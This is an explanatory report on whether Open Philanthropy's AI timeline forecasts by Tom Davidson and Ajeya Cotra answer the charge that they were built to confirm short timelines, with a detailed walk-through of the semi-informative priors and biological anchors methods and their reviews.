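# Do Open Philanthropy's modest AI forecasts answer the charge that its frameworks were built to confirm short timelines?

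## What is the charge, and which forecasts seem to answer it?

Open Philanthropy is a large American philanthropic organization that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It was among the first big funders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. In 2020 and 2021, its staff published several long reports on when AI might match people at nearly all mental work, or change the world economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Critics of such forecasting say that it comes from people who already expected powerful AI soon, and that the frameworks they build tend to confirm that expectation. Two of the reports, by the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, gave modest odds of early arrival, which seems to count against this charge.

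Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. Tuna and Moskovitz have given away more than $4 billion with its help, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). The organisation has made AI safety grants since 2015, and has also supported late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, campaigns to build more housing, work against lead poisoning, and pressure on companies to treat farm animals better. Both forecasts came out under the name Open Philanthropy. The organisation has since become Coefficient Giving and plans to work for many more donors, who can now pay into funds for particular causes.

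Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to do its own forecasting. It compares causes by their importance, by how little money they already attract, and by how much good extra money could do. The importance of AI as a cause depends heavily on timing, since a danger that might arrive in twenty years justifies different spending from one two centuries away. The existing evidence on timing was thin when Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the organisation, reviewed it in 2016 to inform the investigation of AI risk. The longer reports followed a few years later.

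### The terms

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

Cotra forecast transformative AI, or TAI, a term that Open Philanthropy adopted under Holden Karnofsky, then its head. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed tests, AI would qualify if it could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change. It would also qualify if it could do, at about human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages.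 So would AI at the center of a technology that causes such a change, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons. Cotra defined TAI by its effect on growth, as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Karnofsky intended TAI to be a looser term than AGI. A system could transform science while lacking many human abilities, but anything that counts as AGI would very likely pass at least one of his tests for TAI. So TAI by a given year should normally be at least as likely as AGI by that year, and a low probability for AGI does not contradict a higher one for TAI.

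A timeline is a probability distribution over the year transformative AI (TAI) arrives. People usually quote either its median, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival, or the probability of arrival by some fixed year. Neither number determines the other. Suppose that in 2016 Ann and Ben both gave TAI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Ann thinks the chance is the same every year. If that yearly chance is p, the probability of arrival within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so p is about 0.53% and the total reaches 50% after about 132 years, around 2148. Ben thinks the yearly chance starts at zero and climbs steadily as the field grows. His median falls around 2067, about eighty years before Ann's, even though they give the same probability of arrival by 2036.

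The median is useful to someone who asks when the technology will probably come, but a funder deciding whether to prepare now has more use for the early part of the distribution, and can learn little about that from a late median. In this report, "very short timelines" means a view that gives the technology at least a 50% chance of arriving within about ten years of the forecast.

### What Karnofsky believed in 2016

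Karnofsky published his statement in May 2016, as Open Philanthropy was preparing to make AI risk a major priority for the year. He put the probability of transformative AI within the next 20 years at 10% or more, and called that view moderately robust. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 1%. Both figures were lower bounds, and he offered no median. He also wrote that the question shared many properties with things that are nearly impossible to forecast.

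Some of Karnofsky's reasons were stronger than others. He looked first at surveys of experts, and thought the most useful was one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had published in 2014. They had asked leading researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions. The median reply gave a 10% chance of this by 2024, and the mean reply gave the same chance by 2034. But Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff, and that people who bother with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. He found trends in computing power even less useful. Affordable computers might already match the raw processing power of a human brain, or might do so within 20 years, but he saw little connection between this and what AI could do.

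Most of the case rested on Karnofsky's long conversations with three technical advisers. They were Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as "close friends" whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The advisers and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI systems could not. The list was not obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Meanwhile, deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, had advanced quickly. In one well-known image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015. Karnofsky thought that one to three more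 breakthroughs of similar generality might be enough for TAI. The combined views of the people working on the list pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

He acknowledged that the advisers were junior and not a representative sample, and that he did not expect to convince outsiders because the conversations were undocumented. He also said his estimate would have been lower if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, the advisers had given lower odds, or the survey dates had been later. This suggests that he treated the question as open and investigated it honestly, although nobody who wasn't involved could check how the investigation went.

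The statement matters to the charge mainly because of its date. The head of the organisation wrote down a belief about AI timelines four years before Cotra's report and nearly five before Davidson's. He also tied funding to it, writing that AI risk would probably have remained a focus area without the 10% figure, but that he needed that view to rank the cause as highly as he planned to. Still, it was a mild belief in early AI, because a probability of at least 10% over two decades is compatible with both very short timelines and Ann's median in the middle of the next century.

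### Three versions of the charge

The charge is that a forecasting framework was designed or adjusted to confirm its makers' prior expectation of early AI. People can mean different things by this, and which evidence is relevant depends on what they mean.

The boldest reading of the charge, the short-timelines version, is that the researchers picked methods and inputs so that the answer would be very short timelines. This need not involve dishonesty. A forecaster with a dozen uncertain inputs can recheck the ones that give a surprising date and leave alone the ones that give the expected date, without noticing the pattern. Nobody seems to have made this accusation in print against either Davidson's report or Cotra's, but there is a wider suspicion of AI forecasting. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writes that AI researchers have made "strong claims and bold predictions" since the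 field's early days, and blames vague theory, the worldviews of those with a stake in the matter, and "opportunistic temptations". That criticism is about the habits of a whole profession, and it would take a good deal of further work to apply it to one funder's spreadsheets. Researchers also faced some pressure against predicting early dates. Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had likened work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. When prominent people talk like that, predicting an early date can make a forecaster look less respectable.

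The funding version of the charge requires a much weaker forecast. A funder can justify a programme of AI grants if the chance of AI soon is too large to ignore, even if it isn't likely. Tuning would then aim at something like Karnofsky's 10%, and a median several decades away would not weaken the case for the grants. No named critic seems to have set out this version in print either. The best evidence for it comes from Open Philanthropy itself. Karnofsky remarked that the 10% view mattered to the ranking of the cause, and Davidson chose 2036 as his main date so that readers could compare his result with that of Karnofsky, his boss. The choice of date is weak evidence, because anyone honestly testing Karnofsky's estimate would have had to use the same year.

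The funding version of the charge draws on a general incentive. Organisations that advise on a technology look more useful when it seems both powerful and dangerous, whether they are charities, universities or companies with something to sell. This incentive was probably weaker than usual for Open Philanthropy, which also spent money on malaria, farm animals and housing. It would have kept operating if AI had turned out to be a distant prospect, though staff whose careers were in AI risk had more to lose.

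The community version of the charge is that authors, reviewers and assumptions came from one community, so mistakes they shared went uncorrected. It doesn't allege that anyone tuned anything. For this version, there are published critics. David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes the blog Reflective Altruism, writes in *Epistemics Part 1* that effective altruists spread their work through blogs, podcasts and "reports commissioned and published by philanthropic foundations". He says such media "present unique epistemic challenges" and contrasts them with scholarly work, which independent experts vet anonymously. Both forecasts are the type of publication he has in mind. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a similar complaint about researchers who built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside the universities, leaving behind academia's drawbacks and perhaps some of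 its strengths. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a more descriptive account, lists online community-building, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as four means by which the AI safety community developed its ideas and passed them on.

In this version of the charge, much of the bias comes from selection. People who hear the case for near-term AI and find it silly leave for other work. Those who find it compelling stay, and some spend years improving it. After a decade, the arguments for near-term AI are more numerous and polished than the arguments against it, even if everybody reasoned in good faith and even if the people who left were right. A fair-minded newcomer who weighs the available arguments will then lean towards early AI. The balance of arguments is therefore a less reliable guide than it looks, but this does not show that the conclusion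 is false. Biologists have also spent more time on the case for evolution than most outsiders have spent on the case against it.

The acknowledgements in Davidson's report give some support to the community version. Davidson thanks Nick Beckstead for prompting and guiding the investigation, and he lists Karnofsky, Cotra, Muehlhauser, and William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two philosophers who helped to found effective altruism, among those who commented. But he also sent the full report to people with other commitments, including the philosopher Alan Hájek, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the economist Robin Hanson, and he linked to reviews by three academics in an appendix. That is more outside scrutiny than one would expect from the charge, though the reviewers he thanked by name lacked an anonymous referee's power to reject the report.

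Open Philanthropy has also offered prizes for arguments that might change its views on AI timelines and AI risk. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reported 135 entries. One of the two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to an essay arguing that financial markets were not pricing in AGI within the next 30 years. Critics had asked for outside judges, but the organisation used its own staff because the entries were meant to change its own thinking. Schukraft granted that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. Someone who defends the community version of the charge can accept all this and still object that the community was judging its own critics.

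All three versions assume that any bias ran towards early dates, but not every critic accepts this. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, accuses Open Philanthropy of having expected AI too late.

### The two results

Davidson's central estimate gave AGI about an 8% chance by the end of 2036. Cotra's best guess put the median for TAI near 2050, with an 18% chance by 2036 as interpreted in *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Neither forecast is close to very short timelines, and Davidson's figure is even slightly below the 10% that Karnofsky named as a floor, although it concerns a harder target. People who set out to show that AI was imminent would have had little reason to publish either number.

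## How did the semi-informative priors report arrive at 8% by 2036?

Davidson asked his readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. Once a year this person receives a short message with the number of people working on AI, the amount of computation they use, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. By 2021 there is still no AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should then give to AGI by the end of 2036.

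The 8% estimate is what statisticians call a prior, a degree of belief held before looking at more specific evidence. Davidson called his priors semi-informative because they use some general knowledge, such as how long ambitious research projects tend to take, and deliberately leave out everything else. He meant the result as a starting point that readers could adjust up or down based on what they knew about AI itself.

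### Laplace's rule

The simplest way to answer the hermit's question is to use a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for a different problem. Suppose you know only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and you want the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that, before any sunrises were counted, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same answer if you add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and calculate the share of all days that had a sunrise.

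For AGI, each of the 64 years of research between 1956 and 2020 counts as a failed trial. Adding the two imaginary observations gives one success in 66 trials, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. That yearly chance shrinks a little with each further failure, and the total chance over 16 years is about 20%.

Davidson rejected this figure, which is more than twice his eventual answer, because the rule implies that in 1956, before any failures, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of effort and a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten. Ambitious research rarely goes that well, and people at Dartmouth had good reason to know it. Someone who starts out far too optimistic and updates only on the failures so far will still be too optimistic 64 years later.

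Another defect of the rule is that its answer changes with the unit of time, even if nothing about AI research does. The chance of AGI within the first decade drops from 91% to 83% if each trial lasts two years, and rises to 99% if each trial lasts a month.

### The four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's structure but turned its hidden assumptions into inputs that a forecaster has to choose. There are four of them.

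The first-trial probability is the chance of success that the forecaster assigns to the first unit of effort. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Davidson wrote it as 1/N, where a large N means AGI looked hard from the outset.

The number of virtual successes, v, controls how quickly failure wears down that initial estimate. The name comes from the imaginary observations in Laplace's rule, which include one success. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

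1/(N + n/v)

so a small v magnifies every failure. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and researchers then fail for 50 years. With v at 0.1, the yearly chance falls all the way to 1/600. Davidson thought this an overreaction, since 50 failures in a row are no great surprise when each year had only a 1% chance. With v at 10, even a hundred failures only bring the chance down to 1/110, which seemed to him too stubborn. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1.

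The start date determines when failures begin to count. Davidson usually used 1956, though he also tried 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have. The remaining input is the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year or a given increase in research or computation.

With one virtual success, the arithmetic becomes simple enough to do by hand. After n failures, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(N + n), so it fails with probability (N + n − 1)/(N + n). If it does fail, the trial after that fails with probability (N + n)/(N + n + 1), and so on. To find the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply m of these fractions together. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

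m/(N + n + m − 1)

For AGI by 2036, n is 64 and m is 16. Laplace's rule uses N = 2, which gives a probability of 16/81, or 20%. N = 100 gives 16/179, or 8.9%, and N = 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%. The table compares these figures with the probability of AGI within 16 years that the same forecaster should have given in 1956, when n was zero.

| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years, as seen in 1956 | Chance in the 16 years to 2036, after 64 failures |
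|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Failure greatly lowers the estimate of the optimist in the top row but barely changes that of the sceptic in the bottom row, who expected it. Under the formula, the cumulative chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials, so someone who started in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have put even odds on AGI by about 2255.

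### Where 1/300 came from

The answer depends mostly on a single number that nobody can measure. Davidson estimated it from reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to the method from a research group that studies AI trends, warns that the choice of these classes greatly affects the conclusions.

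Davidson gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out projects that failed, he could not take a probability directly from it. On an optimistic estimate, such a field has a 50% chance of reaching its goal within 50 years, which makes the first-trial probability about 1/50. On a conservative estimate, it has a 25% chance within a century, which makes the first-trial probability 1/300. He thought anything below 1/3000 would be hard to defend, because it would give a well-funded field only about a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims in a hundred years.

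He then checked whether the method would predict too many transformative technologies if people applied it elsewhere. If scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten technologies that could transform the world, and each had a high first-trial probability, the method might predict that several would arrive within a few decades. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 per decade, which suggested that the first-trial probability for AGI should be below 1/100. If he instead expected fewer than 0.25 per decade, the limit became 1/300. He placed very little weight on the exact numbers.

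Davidson also considered technologies that transformed work and society. He assumed that there had been two, and that the chance of another in any year depended on how much technological progress occurred that year. AGI can't be more likely than a transformative technology of any kind, so this gave an upper limit of 1/130 on the annual chance of AGI. But there may be no past technology with as large an impact as AGI would have.

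The last class was notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on the future of AI, had found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year of research. This class had the best data, but Davidson thought it was the least relevant to AGI.

He combined the four by judgement and arrived at a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. If he had to pick one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He called all the arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction. His reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions (such as immortality and the cheap conversion of lead into gold) and the time between the first idea of a technology and a working version. He did not work out what those would imply, though some would surely have pointed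 to a much lower number.

With a trial of one calendar year and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. The unit of time doesn't matter, because Davidson chose the probability by asking how likely success would be over many decades. Counting in months gives twelve times as many trials, each with about a twelfth of the chance. The start date also matters little. Counting failures only from 2000 raises the estimate to 4.8%.

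### From 4% to 8% and 15%

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort when a field is growing quickly, so Davidson's second definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the total years researchers had ever spent on AI. He used percentages because he didn't know even roughly how much work AGI would need, and wanted to spread his uncertainty over amounts that differ by factors of ten or more. Percentages also allow for diminishing returns. In most fields, the number of researchers has to grow exponentially just to keep progress steady.

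He needed to know how much faster AI was growing than the research efforts behind his estimate of 1/300. He took ordinary growth to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and AI growth to be 11%, since the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had risen by about that much annually for 20 years. At these rates, AI grows as much in one year as an ordinary field does in about two and a half. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. The formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), which is 8%.

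The faster growth adds both past failures and new chances of success, but the new chances have a larger effect because N is still the largest number in the denominator. The result is sensitive to the growth rate assumed for typical fields. At 8.6% a year, near the top of the range for individual fields in the same data, the estimate falls from 8% to 5.1%.

Davidson's third definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation yet used to develop an AI system. He estimated the first-trial probability in several ways, one of which relied on how many doublings of computation do as much for AI as one doubling of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a certain standard of image recognition 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half doublings in efficiency. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled over the same period.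 Davidson settled on five doublings of computation for each doubling of research.

He started the count with one dollar's worth of computation at 1956 prices and ended it with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had trained for about $4.6 million by 2020. Computation had become about a hundred billion times cheaper by then, so the total increase was about 59 doublings. These are equivalent to about 12 doublings of research, which would take an ordinary field about 190 years. He expected prices to fall another hundredfold by 2036. If the largest project then spent $100 million, computation would double 11 more times, equivalent to about 37 ordinary years of research, and the formula gives a 7% chance. If it spent $100 billion, computation would double 21 more times, equivalent to about 69 years, and the chance would be 12% or 13%. He gave both cases roughly equal weight and took 10% as the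 result of this method.

His other estimates relied on guesses about how much computation it took to produce human intelligence. In one, he gave AGI a 50% chance by the time an AI project used as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he put at 10^24 basic arithmetic operations. GPT-3 had already used about a third of that. In another, he started counting at 10^21 operations, about two weeks of brain activity, and gave AGI a 50% chance by 10^41, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems throughout evolution. In a variant, he spread an 80% chance evenly over the twenty factors of ten between those points and left 20% for larger amounts. With equal weight on the two spending forecasts, these three methods gave about 12%, 18% and 22%. He averaged them with the earlier method to get 15%.

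The biological guesses fit poorly with the rest of the calculation, because the hermit isn't supposed to know anything about how much computation AGI might need. Davidson admitted that they departed somewhat from the spirit of his project, and kept them because they gave broadly similar results to his other method. But they also raise the figure for computation from about 10% to 15%.

### Putting the pieces together

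Davidson now had three answers, 4%, 8% and 15%, and no strong reason to prefer any one. Their simple average is about 9%. In his final calculation, he also set aside some probability for AGI being impossible and adjusted all the weights for the failures since 1956.

To see how the adjustment works, suppose you give equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. The chance of 64 failures in a row is about 12% under the first, 61% under the second and 94% under the third, so after 64 failures the weights should become roughly 7%, 36% and 56%. Updating the weights this way lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. Davidson also reweighted his definitions of a trial, and the possibility that AGI can never exist, in the same way.

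| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date (about 2000) | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
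| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central estimate before rounding was 7.5%. Davidson acknowledged that he set the weights by intuition. He considered the low and high estimates quite extreme, because the low one combines several cautious choices and the high one several bold ones. They aren't the bounds of a statistical confidence interval, and a reader with different intuitions could arrive at an estimate outside them. He published an online calculator so that people could try their own assumptions.

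Epoch AI gives the central forecast as about 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, with a median after 2100. The probabilities rise slowly partly because Davidson assumed that growth in AI research and spending would slow. In his central projection, the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% after that, while spending on the largest project rises to $1 billion by 2036 and then stays there. Trials therefore become less frequent in later years.

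### What 64 years of failure can show

People who doubt that AGI is near often point out that researchers have been promising it since the 1950s. Davidson's framework lets us estimate how much weight that argument deserves, and the result gives some support to both sides.

Past failure counts against very short timelines. With calendar years as trials and 1956 as the start date, the chance of AGI by 2036 can't exceed 20%, however high the first-trial probability. When Davidson counted researcher-years instead, his high estimate was about 15%. The main way to justify a higher probability is to argue that the early decades hardly count because computers were much too weak. Combining a late start date with a high first-trial probability raises the estimate to 25% for researcher-years and 28% for computation. Someone who thinks serious attempts at AGI began around 2000 can therefore hold a much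 higher probability without ignoring past failures.

But past failure alone can't justify a probability far below 5%. Davidson tested this by moving the start date back to 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. If every one of those years counts as a full trial, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to about 0.2%. That count is unreasonable, though, because technology changed so little in most of those years. When he instead weighted each year by its technological progress, its economic growth or the world's population, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. Even with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, which leaves the failures as the only reason for a low estimate, the chance of AGI by 2036 came out between 5% and 7%.

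To get down to 1%, a forecaster has to start with a very low first-trial probability. In the simple model, someone who starts at 1/1000 ends up at 1.5% after 64 years of failure, and would have been at 1.6% without those failures. Such a forecaster may be right, but since the failures barely change the forecast, they need some other reason for thinking, before the research began, that AGI would probably take many centuries.

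### What the hermit doesn't know

The framework leaves out the evidence that most people would look at first, such as what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, and how far researchers have come toward AGI. It also doesn't use surveys of AI researchers, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, or theorems about the limits of computation. Apart from the biological guesses, Davidson kept to these exclusions fairly strictly. He wouldn't even let the hermit rule out AGI by 2023 on the ground that the best systems were still some way off.

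He therefore thought the near-term figures were too high. When he wrote, in 2021, AI systems could beat people at many narrow tasks but weren't close to running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research, and he did not expect them to get there within a few years. The model doesn't account for this. It assumes a constant chance of success in each trial, so it treats AGI as at least as likely to arrive in the next year as in any later one. The simplest fix is to assume that AGI will not arrive by 2025 and to run the model from there. Five of the sixteen years then count as failures, leaving eleven in which AGI could arrive, and the central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%.

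The 4.6% deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it was probably closer to what the model implied for someone who shared Davidson's own view of AI in 2021. It appears as a caveat near the end of a very long document, while the 8% appears in the opening summary. The 4.6% still isn't his overall forecast. He listed other evidence that could raise the number, including expert surveys and Cotra's work, which both gave higher probabilities for the coming decades. Economic history could push it either way. Growth in American income per person has been steady for 150 years, which suggests that nothing dramatic is coming, but some models of growth over many centuries predict a sharp acceleration.

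### The reviews

Robin Hanson, one of the outside reviewers, complained about the presentation. He wrote in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) that a good mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear at the start, so a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest, while readers of a worse one have to "dig deep" for key assumptions scattered throughout. The published version does open with a summary of the four inputs and the main results. But the summary omits that the 8% for researcher-years depends on taking 4.3% as the normal rate of growth, so his complaint is still partly justified.

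The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report together, helped Davidson see what the number of virtual successes means. The number should be high if AGI closely resembles one group of past projects that all took about the same time, because a forecaster can then be confident in the first-trial probability, and low if AGI loosely resembles several groups that differ widely. Davidson's reply to their review also deals at length with the most obvious objection to his method, that research isn't a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success. For example, nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many other things had to come first.

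Davidson had several answers to this. A forecaster can choose a later start date to allow for the years when success was out of the question. Davidson also built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, either in any order or one after another. These models make success very unlikely in the early years. But if you keep the same chance of AGI within the first century, their estimates are within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years. With two separate achievements, the 4.2% for 2036 becomes 5.4%, and with a hundred it becomes 6.9%.

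The estimates go up because the hermit doesn't know how many of the achievements are still missing, and it could be only one. Davidson also considered someone who can tell from the state of AI that three independent problems are still unsolved. With Laplace's generous first-trial probability, each problem has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance that all three are solved is 0.8%. He kept this out of his main results because it needs a judgement about AI research that the hermit can't make. His defence therefore works for the question he set, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants to know when AGI will actually arrive.

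The computer scientist Joseph Halpern thought the report was the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, though he wouldn't have bet money on its conclusions. The draft he read had a central figure of about 7%. When Open Philanthropy asked whether another range would have been better, he replied that if one wanted a single estimate, this was probably as reasonable as any. But he objected to wanting a single estimate at all. A coin you know is fair and a coin you know nothing about both get a probability of 50%, but your confidence in the two numbers is very different. Halpern thought Davidson had lost that difference by averaging many models into one figure. He also doubted that anyone could list all the relevant factors, such as a government turning against AI research or one country attacking another to stop it from getting AGI first.

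Halpern wanted to keep the whole set of probabilities, with a weight on each, and use a decision rule that limits how much the decision-maker could regret the choice. Davidson agreed that averaging the probabilities makes sense only for people who want to maximise expected value, and that his results were one perspective among several. He illustrated the difference with a made-up choice about whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing returns 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing returns 1 in either case. AGI is far away according to four of five equally plausible models. Investing therefore returns only 3/5 on average, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But the most an investor could regret is 1, while someone who doesn't invest could regret 2 if the fifth model is right, so Halpern's rule favours investing. In this example, at least,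 taking the uncertainty more seriously makes a funder more inclined to prepare for early AGI.

A dispute about the reviews arose in 2022. Nick Beckstead, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, was by then at the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, he offered large sums for arguments that would change the fund's views on AI, and explained that he was "heavily citing" Open Philanthropy reports. In the discussion that followed, a commenter objected that academic reviewers had assessed Davidson's work very negatively. The commenter argued that anyone who agreed with those reviewers would not base decisions on such reports in the way that Karnofsky and Beckstead recommended.

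Davidson disagreed. In the passages the commenter had quoted, the reviewers Halpern, Hájek and Strasser said that the numbers were too precise, or that one probability measure was not enough. They did not say that the estimate was too high or too low, or that people should worry less about AI. Davidson thought both reviews were more positive than the commenter had made them sound. He conceded that two reviewers of his separate report on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth gave much lower probabilities than he did.

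Halpern questioned whether a single number was a good basis for decisions, which is a serious criticism of a report written for a funder. But that is different from complaining that Davidson had made AGI look too close. Halpern was invited to propose a lower figure and didn't.

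## How did the biological anchors report arrive at a median near 2050?

Cotra based her forecast on evidence that Davidson left out of his. By 2020, researchers were making their best AI systems by training large neural networks, which improved fairly predictably with more training computation. She estimated how much computation those methods would need to train a "transformative model", a single model that would bring about TAI if people ran enough copies of it, and then the year in which some project could first afford the training.

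She released the work in September 2020 as a draft. In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She also asked readers not to share the main charts on social media. In an interview the following year, she told the AI researcher Daniel Filan that she had been sick of the project by the time she released the draft. Some people she respected had also worried that a more official-looking document would encourage companies to invest in making AI more powerful.

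Earlier forecasts had also compared computers with brains. In the 1990s, writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power and how quickly computing was getting cheaper, and concluded that AGI would arrive when a brain's worth of computing cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra said that such forecasts tended to land between 2010 and 2030. She thought they were too early because they counted only the computation needed to run a mind and left out the search for the right program. In machine learning, that search is done by training, which takes vastly more computation than running the finished program.

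Cotra's focus on computation is open to question, since AI also needs data and good ideas. Epoch AI's guide to the model, written with detailed comments from Cotra, gives some reasons for this focus. Many of the designs behind modern AI were decades old and only became competitive when researchers could run them on much faster machines. The computation used in training had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, far more than the measured gains from better algorithms.

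### From a brain to a training run

The first number in the model is the computing power of the human brain, which Cotra took from a report by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has roughly 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires about once a second. For his central estimate, Carlsmith counted each firing as about one arithmetic operation, which gives 10^15 operations a second. He considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. Computation inside the nerve cells would change the total only if each cell did a great deal of it, because there are about a thousand times fewer cells than synapses.

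An AI model might need more computing power than the brain, or less. Cotra compared human inventions with their natural equivalents and found that the inventions were usually worse. Eyes are sharper than cameras and take fewer resources to make. Solar panels capture more of the sun's energy than leaves do, but take far more resources to produce. By one comparison of energy use, human designs were 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. But a model could transform the economy without doing everything a brain does, and she thought this might reduce the computing power needed by a factor of ten. She settled on 10^16 operations a second, ten times her figure for the brain, with a very wide range on either side.

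This reasoning is awkward because the brain doesn't change. A forecaster in 1980 could have started from the same 10^15 and perhaps reached the same requirement, even though algorithms improved a great deal over the next forty years. Cotra's main answer was to make the range so wide that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would hardly change the result.

Cotra next estimated how much training a model of this size would need. Based on the neural networks of the time, it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.75 × 10^11 for GPT-3. Theory suggests that the number of examples a model needs to learn from should rise in proportion to its number of parameters, while experiments on language models pointed to a slower increase. Cotra assumed that the number of examples is proportional to the number of parameters to the power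 of 0.8, so a model ten times larger needs about six times as many. For her transformative model, that meant about 10^13 examples.

If the model runs for one second on each example, training takes 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 operations. Cotra's calculation combined whole ranges instead of middle values and gave a result closer to 10^30.

But an example can last much longer than a second. A language model's guess at the next word can be checked immediately, while a program that plays the computer game StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute match before there is a result. A student may spend an hour on a hard maths problem before checking the answer, and evolution depends on whether an animal reproduces, which can take years to settle. Cotra called the time it takes to get a result the effective horizon. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to it, so a model that learns from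 hour-long examples takes 3,600 times as much computation to train as one that learns from one-second examples.

Nobody knew what horizon a transformative model would need or had studied the question directly. Horizons had grown as researchers took on harder tasks, from about seven seconds for Atari-playing programs in 2015 to five to ten minutes for the best game-playing systems by 2020. Cotra considered very long horizons mainly because a transformative model might have to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, as people do. Training that ability might require many complete episodes of mastering something new, each of which would take a person hours or longer.

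She divided the possible horizon lengths into three anchors. The short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long from about 12 days to about 32 years. Each range covers a factor of a thousand, and she gave equal probability to each factor of ten within it.

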